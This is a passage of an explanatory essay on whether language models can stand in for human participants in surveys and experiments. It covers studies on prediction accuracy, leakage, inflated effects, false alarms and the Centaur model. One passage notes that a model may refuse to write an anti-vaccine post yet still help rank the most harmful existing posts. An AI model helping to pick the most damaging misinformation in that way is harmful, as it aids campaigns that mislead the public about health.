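But the 70 and 40 percent figures still came from people. If younger people turn against the vaccine next month and only 20 percent intend to get it, the adjusted figure falls to 32.5 percent. A model whose training ended before the change would miss it. This is the main argument of *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's site Silver Bulletin, which describes polling as collecting new data, whereas silicon sampling "produces no new data". Aaru gives its simulated respondents the news such people would probably read, which could help with changes that journalists have already noticed. Silver adds that original data become more valuable as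 AI makes statistical inference cheaper.

An experiment can be used for measurement or prediction. The flu agency's human effect of 0.30 points measures what a sample of people reported after reading two messages, but the agency mainly wants to use it to predict what the public will do. Recht considers silicon sampling absurd but calls language models excellent at prediction, and says the academic disagreement is entirely about measurement and interpretation. That overstates how well the models predict. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size, and these errors would matter even to an agency with no interest in measuring opinion.

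### Good scores on a narrow record

The psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri think the available record of language models' predictions makes the models look more accurate than they are. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025), they expect investment in simulated participants to entrench the practices that keep cognitive science narrow, despite the hope that such participants will let researchers study more kinds of people in more settings. Researchers would then have "illusions of generalizability", believing that their findings apply more widely than they do.

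Psychologists have recruited participants mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and the text used to train models leans towards the same societies. A model's agreement with past studies is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how people elsewhere would respond. Suppose a model predicts the direction of an effect correctly in 85 percent of studies on WEIRD participants and in 50 percent of other studies, which is no better than chance. On an archive in which 90 percent of the studies are on WEIRD participants, it would score 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 50 = 81.5 percent. If only 10 percent were, it would score 53.5 percent.

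Relying on language models can narrow the tasks researchers study as well as the populations. Agnew and colleagues point out that psychologists also study reaction times, facial expressions and pupil width, for which text is a poor substitute. Researchers who relied on language models would tend to ask questions that the models can answer. In an interview with Scientific American, Messeri and Crockett described the danger as scientists "producing more while understanding less".

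Defenders can answer that human studies generalise poorly too. The flu agency may learn less about retired bus drivers from a laboratory study of 200 undergraduates than from a model trained on a great deal of writing by and about older people. It is fairer to compare the model with the study the agency would otherwise run than with an ideal one. This is a good reply, but it doesn't support using a model that has only been shown to agree with students. If a reminder raises intention by 0.30 points among students and 0.10 among pensioners, a model that matches the students perfectly overstates the effect on pensioners by 0.20 points. The student study would be wrong about pensioners by the same amount, but its readers can at least see who took part.

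A published response, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls Crockett and Messeri's critique "correct but incomplete". It says they conflate models that replace participants with models that make it easier to study more diverse people. It blames structural barriers for the field's persistent narrowness. This defends models as research tools but does not rebut the objection to replacing participants.

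Researchers could address the objection by testing models on new studies of the people the archive leaves out, and the models might do well. But someone would have to run those human studies first, and a large part of simulation's appeal was avoiding them.

### What participants lose

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to substitute models for participants, from 13 papers and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. Ten were broadly in favour and only one was critical. Agnew and colleagues think better models may overcome several practical obstacles, including false statements, attitudes fixed at the date of training, and poor coverage of minority opinions.

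Agnew and colleagues do not think better models can restore the power people lose when simulations replace them. A person can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. A simulated participant does none of this for them, so control passes to the developers. Agnew and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 account of public participation, which requires those in charge to share power as well as collect views. They are especially troubled by proposals to fix undiverse data by simulating women and racial minorities, since researchers have long excluded and exploited these groups.

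People can also change their minds. Harding and colleagues give the example of American attitudes to LGBT issues, which shifted quickly in the 2000s, and conclude that a model offers a snapshot of opinion over some past period. Agnew and colleagues mention the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, which changed how social media users felt about privacy. A model trained before then would not have predicted the change. Retraining fixes this only after people have expressed the new attitude somewhere.

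The objection from consent and voice is weaker for some studies than for others. Someone who earns a dollar for rating two flu reminders has agreed to take part and can stop, but has no say over the question or what the agency does with the answer. Replacing that person with a model takes away little power, though Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise such shallow participation. People have more power in a public consultation, or in an interview study where they can tell researchers that they are asking the wrong questions. Hoda Heidari and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined whether models could replace participants in qualitative research, and she reported that they could not, "no matter how good the technology is".

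The best argument for using models in place of people is that it protects participants. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that the practical obstacles do not weaken this argument, and a researcher studying what to say to a suicidal person has good reason to accept an imperfect model. They also accept that some communities may prefer not to take part, but they want researchers to ask those communities.

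### Where the positions part

If a model correctly predicted the result of every human study, including the size of each effect, the worries about narrow benchmarks and extrapolation would disappear, along with Lin's complaint about treating a model as the average human. The loss of consent and voice would remain, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. The model's answers would still not be observations of anyone. That would matter to a government reporting what its citizens think, or to a psychologist who wants to know why people respond as they do, but hardly at all to an agency choosing which of two reminders to send. People would also have to keep taking part in studies to check whether the model was still right.

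No such model exists, and most of the practical disagreement is about how far existing ones fall short. Advocates and critics give different answers to six questions that evidence can address:

- Can a model predict the results of studies that its training data did not contain, including the size of the effects?
- When a model matches what people say in a questionnaire, does the match extend to what they do, such as turning up at the pharmacy?
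- Do simulated participants differ from one another as people do, or does the model return one typical answer for each kind of person?
- Does changing the message in a prompt change only the message, or does it also alter the simulated person who reads it?
- How many human answers does it take to correct a model's errors, and do the simulated answers then add enough to be worth having?
- When simulated people talk to each other, do they persuade, cooperate and fall out as real groups do?

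## Predicting the results of survey experiments

Researchers have archived enough survey experiments to test a model on hundreds of effects at once. But the flu agency's extra sentence, "A dose is reserved for you", is new. A model's good score on the archived experiments should reassure the agency only if the results were not in the model's training data and the new reminder is similar enough to the treatments in those experiments.

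### Seventy American experiments

For their *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to leave out treatments that had no effect. The collection contains 469 effects from 119,330 participants, or about 1,700 per experiment.

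As in the agency's simulation, the researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative set of American personas in every condition. They then compared the average answers between conditions, so they never had to ask GPT-4 whether a treatment would work.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. A 2024 draft of the paper, with slightly different counts, reported a correlation of 0.85, which would mean that the simulated effects account for about 72 percent of the variation in the real ones (0.85² ≈ 0.72). Correlations were lower in a second archive, of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, as the agency would with ten reminders.

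GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts, in which individual mistakes partly cancel. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had found something similar for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, and those of 119 experts at 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so one model's accuracy is little evidence of another's.

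In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predictions combined with the human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. This happens when two forecasters make partly different mistakes. If each typically misses by 0.10 standard deviations and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average typically misses by 0.10 × √((1 + 0.5) / 2) ≈ 0.087. An agency with experienced campaign staff should collect their forecasts as well as the model's.

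GPT-4 predicted the sizes of effects much less accurately than their ranking, overestimating them by a factor of about two. The agency couldn't reliably correct this by halving every simulated effect, because the factor of two is an average. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) report overestimates of 2 to 10 times in earlier work. An effect inflated tenfold would still be five times too large after halving. They also report that models got the direction of significant effects wrong in 10 to 32 percent of cases.

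GPT-4 generally did well across demographic groups, though Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Predictions from open-weight models also correlated highly with the real effects. Anyone can download and keep these models, so researchers can still repeat the study with them if a company changes or retires a model like GPT-4.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley worries that a model may refuse to write such a post but still help someone choose the most harmful of several existing ones. The flu agency's opponents can use a model to rank messages as easily as the agency can.

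### What a significant simulated result is worth

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, collected 156 experiments from five leading journals. In each, participants had read about an invented situation and answered questions about it. The researchers had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 take the participants' place, then ran the original analyses on the models' answers.

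According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the models sometimes struggled with concepts familiar to people or gave identical answers in every run, so the team added explanations and constraints. If researchers make such changes after seeing whether the results agree with the original studies, they can raise a model's score without making it better at predicting the results of new studies. To avoid this, Aher and colleagues chose their prompts before looking at results.

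The three models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects (the overall difference that one factor makes) and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a reminder works on pensioners but not on students. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found a similar gap in published research on media effects, with 84 of 111 main effects reproduced (76 percent) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27 percent). Interactions also replicate poorly in studies with people, partly because detecting them takes far larger samples.

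The models succeeded much less often in studies that Cui and colleagues classed as socially sensitive, such as those about race and gender. Ning Li, who led the team, said that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms, and he attributed this to developers' safeguards. If so, the problem may not shrink as models improve. An agency should trust its simulation less when comparing messages about why one ethnic group has lower vaccination rates than when comparing messages about pharmacy opening hours.

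The models also produced significant effects in 68 to 83 percent of cases where the human study found none. An earlier version of the paper gives figures for GPT-4 alone, which can be used to work out how reliable its significant results are. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0 percent of the main effects and gave a significant result in 71.6 percent of cases where the human study found no significant effect.

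Suppose a team has 100 ideas for messages, 10 of which work. The table compares GPT-4 with a human experiment that has the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

| | Human experiment | GPT-4 as participants |
|---|---|---|
| Working ideas with a significant result | 0.80 × 10 = 8 | 0.760 × 10 = 7.6 |
| Useless ideas with a significant result | 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 | 0.716 × 90 = 64.4 |
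| Share of significant results that are right | 8 / 12.5 = 64% | 7.6 / 72.0 = 10.6% |

An idea picked at random has a 10 percent chance of success, and one that GPT-4 marked as significant has a 10.6 percent chance. The 28 ideas that the simulation rejected include 2.4 of the 10 good ones. The calculation assumes that the 90 useless ideas resemble the null results in journals. Some of those results may come from human studies that were too small to detect a small effect.

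Li attributes the false alarms to people being distracted and answering noisily, whereas repeated calls to one model differ little from each other. The simulated groups therefore lie further apart, with less variation inside each. With 400 people per group, the standard error is √(2/400) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, so a message with a trivial effect of 0.04 is well within the noise. If the model overstates standardised effects fourfold, as the agency's simulation did, the effect becomes 0.16, which is more than twice the standard error and therefore significant. Adding more simulated participants, which costs almost nothing, makes such false alarms more likely.

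Ranking avoids part of this problem, because doubling every simulated effect leaves their order unchanged. Suppose that the real effects of the 100 ideas follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the team tests the ten ideas with the largest simulated effects. The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if simulated and real effects correlate at r, the ten chosen ideas have an average real effect of about 0.05 + r × 1.75 × 0.10. At r = 0.5, this is about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 expected from a random choice. At r = 0, it is also 0.05. The gain from ranking therefore depends on the correlation among ideas of the kind the team is testing. A correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects may overstate it, since guessing which subjects produce large effects is easier than guessing which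 of ten similar sentences works best.

### How well people reproduce human results

Judging a score of 76 percent on published findings requires knowing what a fresh sample of people would score. A large project that repeated published social-science findings, reported in *Nature* in 2026, confirmed about half of them. Earlier, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and confirmed 11. The rate for experiments that use invented scenarios may be higher, since they are easy to repeat exactly. But if it were also near half, a perfect simulation of people would reproduce about half of the findings in the archive that Cui and colleagues used, and GPT-4's 76 percent would mean that it matches published results more often than people do.

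The model could get such a score because the papers were in its training data, or because it produces an effect in the expected direction for almost any hypothesis. The 71.6 percent rate for nulls suggests the second explanation. A model that found the expected effect 72 percent of the time, whether or not the effect was real, would appear to replicate 72 percent of any literature.

Effect sizes give a clearer comparison. In the earlier version of the study, only 19.4 percent of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original human effect. If two human studies of the same size measure the same real effect, the 95 percent interval from one contains the estimate from the other about 83 percent of the time.

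Sampling error in the human results also limits how high the correlation can be. With 1,700 people in two equal groups, the standard error of an effect is about 0.05 standard deviations. If real effects varied across experiments with a standard deviation of 0.10, a model that predicted every true effect exactly would correlate with the measured ones at 0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.90. A second run of every experiment on new people would correlate with the first at about 0.80. By this rough calculation, a correlation of 0.85 leaves little room for improvement in ranking the experiments in the *Nature* archive, though the predicted effects are still twice as large as they should be.

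### Whether the model already knew the answer

Leakage is the presence of a study or its results in the model's training data. Besides journal articles, findings appear in working papers, conference talks, abstracts on researchers' CVs and press reports, often long before a journal publishes them. A model trained on an experiment's result can reproduce it through simulated participants without being able to predict the next one.

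The usual way to check whether a model is recalling published results is to test it on studies that came out after its training data ended. In the *Nature* study, correlations remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cutoff. This is good evidence that recall doesn't explain the main result, though the model had probably read about similar experiments. If it has read five studies of vaccine reminders and correctly predicts the results of a sixth, the prediction is still useful to an agency. But if the sixth reminder works differently from the others, a prediction based on the general pattern will be wrong.

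Researchers can also rule out recall by writing new material, if they do it properly. In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* described a test in which GPT-4 predicted the answers to new personality questionnaires months before anyone filled them in. GPT-4 had made up some of the traits they measured from a Bosch oven manual. The test rules out leakage, but it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 can predict treatment effects, because predicting how answers to different questions correlate is easier than predicting how a message will change them.

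When no new data exist, researchers can test for recall by editing the facts in the prompt. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* applied this test to four models that estimated what people in 125 countries believe about others' climate action. The prompts included each country's GDP and its people's own willingness to act. The researchers then swapped the country names, or reversed the figures so that high values became low. A model's estimates should follow the country name if it is relying on memory, and the figures if it is using the prompt.

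Reversing willingness raised the average error for all four models, from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points for GPT and from 5.4 to 6.2 for Claude. GPT's correlation with the real values fell to about zero, and Claude's fell from 0.47 to 0.24. All four models were therefore using the prompt. Claude, the most accurate, changed least. It may have partly remembered the true values for each country, relied more on other facts in the prompt, or both.

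Studies that are absent from one model's training data may be included in a later model's. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained on 63 of the studies that Cui and colleagues released, with others held back for testing. Anyone who tests that model on the whole archive will partly be testing its memory of those 63 studies. The same happens less visibly whenever a developer trains a general model on newer web pages, so each new model needs to be tested on new experiments.

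### Current models on studies from 2026

The most extensive test of current models asks them to forecast the results of whole studies, without simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave six models, ranging from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, the registered plans for economics trials and compared their forecasts with results that came out later. One typical question asked by how many percentage points a set of minimum-order offers would change the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something.

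To guard against leakage, she gave the models no internet access and tested each one only on papers whose findings became public after its cutoff. She searched companion papers, talks, CVs and the press for earlier disclosures and excluded any paper with one. She also prompted the models to list any results they recalled. They listed none for the papers she kept but did recall results from some of the excluded papers, so this check can catch at least some leakage.

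On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt's main measure is the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. It was 0.040 for always predicting zero, 0.035 for predicting the average of the other papers, 0.030 for GPT-5.1, and between 0.021 and 0.024 for the five newer models. Part of that error comes from sampling noise in the human results. Subtracting the noise where the data allow lowers Astra's figure to 0.0145, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.12 standard deviations.

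An average error of 0.12 is clearly better than ignorance, but it is nearly as large as the effect of a good reminder in the agency's experiment, about 0.15. Vivalt found that a few papers with very bad forecasts account for much of the average error, so a typical forecast has a smaller error and an occasional one has a much larger error. Every model still did better than the average of the remaining papers after the papers it forecast most accurately, up to about half of them, were dropped. If the models had succeeded because of a few leaked results, that advantage should have disappeared.

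Inflated effects seem to be a much smaller problem here. A line fitted to the reported effects against Astra's forecasts has a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean the forecasts were on the right scale. GPT-4's simulated participants, whose effects were twice as large as the real ones, would imply a slope nearer 0.5. The two results differ in the model, the kind of study and the method, so we can't tell whether the newer model or the use of forecasts explains the difference.

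Vivalt's models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75 to 83 percent of the time, but for GPT-5.1 it did so only 65 percent of the time. Predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the agency could use the width to decide which reminders most need a human test. It could also rank reminders by the upper end of the range instead of the average, since an uncertain idea may be worth trying. Ranking this way would change 21 to 40 percent of the choices for someone picking the top tenth of Vivalt's outcomes.

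The models may do worse on a new experiment than they did on Vivalt's sample. The registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, but she could not match most of them to a single number in the papers, and only 1,459 entered the main analysis. Researchers decide which outcomes to report, and the reported ones may be easier to predict. She also kept only trials with detailed plans, and the models generally did better on trials with longer descriptions.

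### Training a model on past experiments

Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve on a general model by training it to predict each real participant's answer from their demographic profile, the condition they saw and the question. For this they built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American survey experiments. The experiments all came from TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs experiments on national samples for researchers.

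To test whether this carries over to new studies, they trained on 170 experiments and held back 40. They compared simulated and human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, for their histogram to match the human one. Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B had a distance of 0.205, as a fraction of the answer scale's width, which was no better than spreading answers evenly over the scale (0.203). Training cut the distance by 26 percent, to 0.151. GPT-4o, which is much larger but was not trained on these data, scored 0.174. Redrawing the human sample at random gives 0.125, the best achievable score, so the trained model closed almost half of the gap between GPT-4o and that score.

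Its accuracy in predicting individual answers fell slightly, from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Kolluri and colleagues explain this as a side effect of matching the spread of people's answers. If answers vary for reasons that the profile doesn't capture, a model minimises its error on individuals by always giving the average answer, so a model that reproduces the spread will miss more often.

Training on some conditions of a study and predicting the others produced larger gains. The distance for a smaller model fell by 71 percent, from 0.219 to 0.063. This could help the agency if it has tested six reminders on people and wants to predict responses to a seventh. The agency may not need much data, since improvement levelled off at about 10 percent of the participants in each study, though Kolluri and colleagues think this may be because their models are small.

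None of these scores measures a treatment effect, which a model can miss even when it matches people's answers. Kolluri and colleagues argue that matching the distribution of answers in each condition should help, because every statistic in an experiment depends on those distributions. But the agency's human effect is 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 0.05 of the scale's width, and the trained model's distance from the human answers is three times as large.

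Li and Ji tested whether accurate predictions of individual answers come with accurate predictions of treatment effects. Across the 62 countries in their climate experiment, the rank correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in treatment effects was 0.10. For one model, the ten countries with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects had only three in common. They also found no consistent relationship in two further international experiments, with 20,785 participants. The trained models may well predict effects better than their untrained versions, but the 26 percent figure isn't enough to establish that.

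### A test that could settle it

The advance predictions that would justify replacing participants would also rule out leakage more reliably than a search for leaked results, because the results would not exist yet. TESS would be a good place to collect them, since its experiments will be run anyway and adding predictions to each would take little extra work. The predictions should cover every experiment and outcome in the plan, including those that researchers later decide not to report. Otherwise, the score will again be based on the results that were considered worth publishing.

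At present, the best evidence for simulated participants comes from GPT-4, while the best evidence for recent models comes from forecasts. Researchers should have each model both simulate the participants and forecast the results directly. They could then compare the two methods with each other, with human forecasters and with a prediction of zero effect, all on the same experiments. Repeating some of the experiments on a second human sample would show how much of the remaining error comes from the model.

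If simulated effects were the right size on average, with no more false alarms than a human study, and this held for race and gender as well as for less sensitive topics, the agency could reasonably act on simulated results for the kinds of reminder the test had covered.

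## Laboratory games and decision tasks

Many laboratory tasks ask people to work something out, often what another player will do, whereas survey experiments mostly ask them what they think. Economists and psychologists have written about the best-known tasks so often that a model can return the textbook result without deciding as people do. Testing the model on obscure games and new variants of familiar ones helps show whether it is repeating published results or deciding as people do.

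### The 11 to 20 game

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published the 11 to 20 money request game in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels, from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request. Each receives the amount requested, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.

Asking for 20 is safe. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and earn 39. A player who expects the other to ask for 19 should ask for 18, and so on down. The request therefore shows roughly how many steps ahead a player has thought. Economists call this level-k reasoning.

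Players can't all do best by making the same request, because asking for one shekel less than everyone else usually earns more. Perfect reasoners would have to randomise in a way that makes every request they use earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15.

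| Request | Perfect reasoners | People (108 students) | People, changed rule (72 students) | Average earnings against the 108 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 3% | 14.2 or less |

Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. The changed rule also gave the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. This change doesn't affect how often perfect reasoners would choose each number, but the share of people asking for 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent.

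### Eight models and a list of failed remedies

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the game to eight models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in 1,000 separate sessions each. Every model's answers differed from the students' by more than chance could explain. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose requests varied more than people's. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as before when the rules changed.

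A model that always asks for 19 does not behave like the students, and it is not a perfect reasoner either, because an opponent who noticed the pattern could ask for 18 and collect the bonus every time.

Gao and colleagues then tried common ways of making the models' answers more human. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding phrases such as "take a deep breath", hardly changed the largest models' answers and did not make the smaller models' answers more human. Personas built from the demographic details of 143 Americans who had played the game did not make the answers more human either. Switching the prompt's language, or telling the model to play as a human or as a rational player, did change some models' answers, although the rules were the same. When the prompt contained three sample answers, the models mostly gave numbers close to them. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were given Arad and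 Rubinstein's paper to consult, their answers moved closer to the students', but a significant gap remained.

The only success came from fine-tuning GPT-4o on the students' published choices and reasons, after which a statistical test detected no difference between its answers and theirs. The researchers trained and tested it on the same data, so this shows only that GPT-4o can copy the distribution of answers it was trained on.

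Gao and colleagues suspected that models do better in famous games because they remember those games. They asked each model to reproduce the instructions of the 11 to 20 game and of the "beauty contest", in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. The models recalled the beauty contest correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time and the 11 to 20 game almost never. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. These results are consistent with the suspicion, though the two games also differ in other ways.

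Some failures were misreadings of the rules. Both Claude models, for example, sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but that alone would not produce the spread of answers found among people, who stop reasoning after different numbers of steps.

### Testing a sample from 883,320 games

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tried to correct the same failure. GPT-4o with no persona asked for 19 in 87 percent of 1,000 runs. They wrote ten short personas, most of which told the model how many steps ahead to think, and searched for the mixture that best reproduced the students' choices. The best mixture gave 47 percent of the weight to a persona that varied between one and three steps, 34 percent to one that varied between none and five, and 11 percent to one that picked low numbers at random.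 The KL divergence from the students' choices, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

A good fit to one set of answers is weak evidence that personas will predict people's choices in other versions of a game. Manning and Horton wrote ten personas of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number, and the best mixture of them matched the students' choices exactly. On two versions of the game with changed rules, that mixture predicted people's choices less accurately than GPT-4o with no persona. The personas about steps of reasoning cut the mismatch on those versions by 84 and 71 percent, although the researchers had fitted them only to the original game.

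They next invented four similar games and recruited 955 people online to play them. The fitted personas reduced the mismatch by 53 to 73 percent compared with plain GPT-4o. In two of the games, the personas predicted the new players' behavior better than Arad and Rubinstein's student data did, so a calibrated simulation can predict people's behavior better than data from a different group of people.

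Because results from four games chosen by the researchers can't show how well the method would work on other games, Manning and Horton listed six features of such games, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. The possible combinations of these features gave 883,320 distinct games. They drew 1,500 at random and assigned each to about three people. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained.

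Because the games were sampled at random, the results support a claim about the games nobody played. For each sampled game, the researchers calculated how much more probability the simulation gave to people's actual choices than a rival forecast did. The average of these advantages estimates the average over the whole list, just as a random sample of voters estimates an electorate's opinion. The games don't need to resemble one another, though greater variety makes the estimate less precise. Precision depends mainly on the number of games. If the advantage, measured in logarithms, had a standard deviation of 1.0 across games, the standard error would be 1.0 / √1,490 ≈ 0.026, even with only three players in each.

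The result applies only to games on the list from which the sample was drawn. A game with three players, or one about sharing money with a stranger, could not be selected, so the sample provides no evidence about it. The result is also limited to GPT-4o, online workers and people playing a game for the first time. Because it is an average, it can't identify which unplayed games the simulation gets badly wrong.

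Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the personas gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning, and 1.38 times as much as the predictions of game theory. They gave those choices only 1.22 times as much probability as an even guess across all permitted numbers. The personas are an improvement, but these ratios imply that plain GPT-4o, the limited-reasoning model and game theory all did worse than the even guess, plain GPT-4o by a factor of about 1.54 / 1.22 ≈ 1.26.

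The flu agency could copy the design by combining ten openings, ten reasons and five closing lines into 500 possible reminders and testing a random 50 on people. It could then estimate how well its simulation predicts responses to the other 450, but not to reminders that give a new kind of reason.

### Centaur and its claim to generality

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model of human behavior, and Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The tasks include choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering letters and picking the odd one out of three objects. To build Centaur, the researchers transcribed each session into plain text and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to predict what the participant did next.

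Centaur was trained on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Judging by the test scores, it typically gave about 64 percent probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

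Three further tests used experiments outside the training data. The first was a familiar learning task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur assigned about 60 percent probability to people's choices, compared with 54 percent for the specialised model. In the second, participants chose among three slot machines, whereas the closest training experiments had two. Centaur's figure was 66 percent and the specialised model's was 38. The third involved logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data, and Centaur again predicted people better than Llama did. The first two tests closely resemble experiments in the training set, so they are weaker support for the claim that Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment that words can describe.

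In all these comparisons, Centaur saw a person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. A simulated participant has no such record and must build on its own choices from the first trial, which is harder. Binz and colleagues also ran three simulations of this kind. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a critique that tested Centaur on tasks including one where participants must adapt after conditions reverse, found that although Centaur predicts people's next choices well, the behaviour it generates differs systematically from theirs.

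Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and deleted the instructions, leaving the record of what happened on each trial. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and it did so again when the instructions told it always to answer J. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two of the four. They concluded that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers, such as a person's tendency to repeat a choice.

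The J test is less damaging than it looks, because the record showed that the participant was plainly not always choosing J, and a good predictor should have expected that person to go on ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so it does use the context. The test with only the choices is more troubling, because a researcher simulating a new experiment has no past choices to supply. Liu and Ding don't reject the approach but ask for more unusual test cases. Gao and colleagues ran Centaur on one such case, the 11 to 20 game. Its answers varied more than most models' did but still didn't match people's.

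Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He notes that before *Nature* published the paper, Centaur's developers toned down their claim to have built the first unified model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers must compare mechanisms as well as outputs before calling a system human-like. A stand-in participant needs only what Lin calls functional equivalence, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* accepts that an opaque simulator could be valuable in that role.

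*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using models like Centaur to generate data for automated research, and says this data is often hard to distinguish from people's. But it also says researchers must keep calibrating any simulator against held-out human data.

### Small changes in wording and well-established effects

An experimental treatment is often a small change in a text, so a simulated participant has to respond to the small changes that matter to people. Schröder and colleagues tested this by rewording moral scenarios, as in changing "she took the wallet to return it" to "she took the wallet to resell it" (an invented example). People's ratings changed with the meaning, but the models' ratings changed little.

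A model could pass most archive tests and still fail this one, because few archives contain pairs of near-identical sentences with opposite meanings. The test is deliberately hard, and a stronger model may interpret such sentences correctly. But Gao and colleagues also found the reverse fault, in which answers shifted when only the language of the prompt changed. A simulation with both faults would miss some real treatment effects and produce some false ones.

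Well-established effects should be easier for models to reproduce, since models are trained on text about them. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that reconstructs published experiments, runs simulated participants through them and repeats the original statistical analysis. Its first 12 studies include famous ones, such as Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing and Solomon Asch's on how people form impressions of others. A later paper by the same group, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), scored models only on the 45 hypotheses that subsequent human studies support, so if a model fails to reproduce an effect, it can't be because the effect was never real.

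The main score estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. If the human data make an effect 95 percent likely and the simulated data make it 20 percent likely, the score in its simplest form is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across ten models, each tested with four kinds of prompt. When people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the published size.

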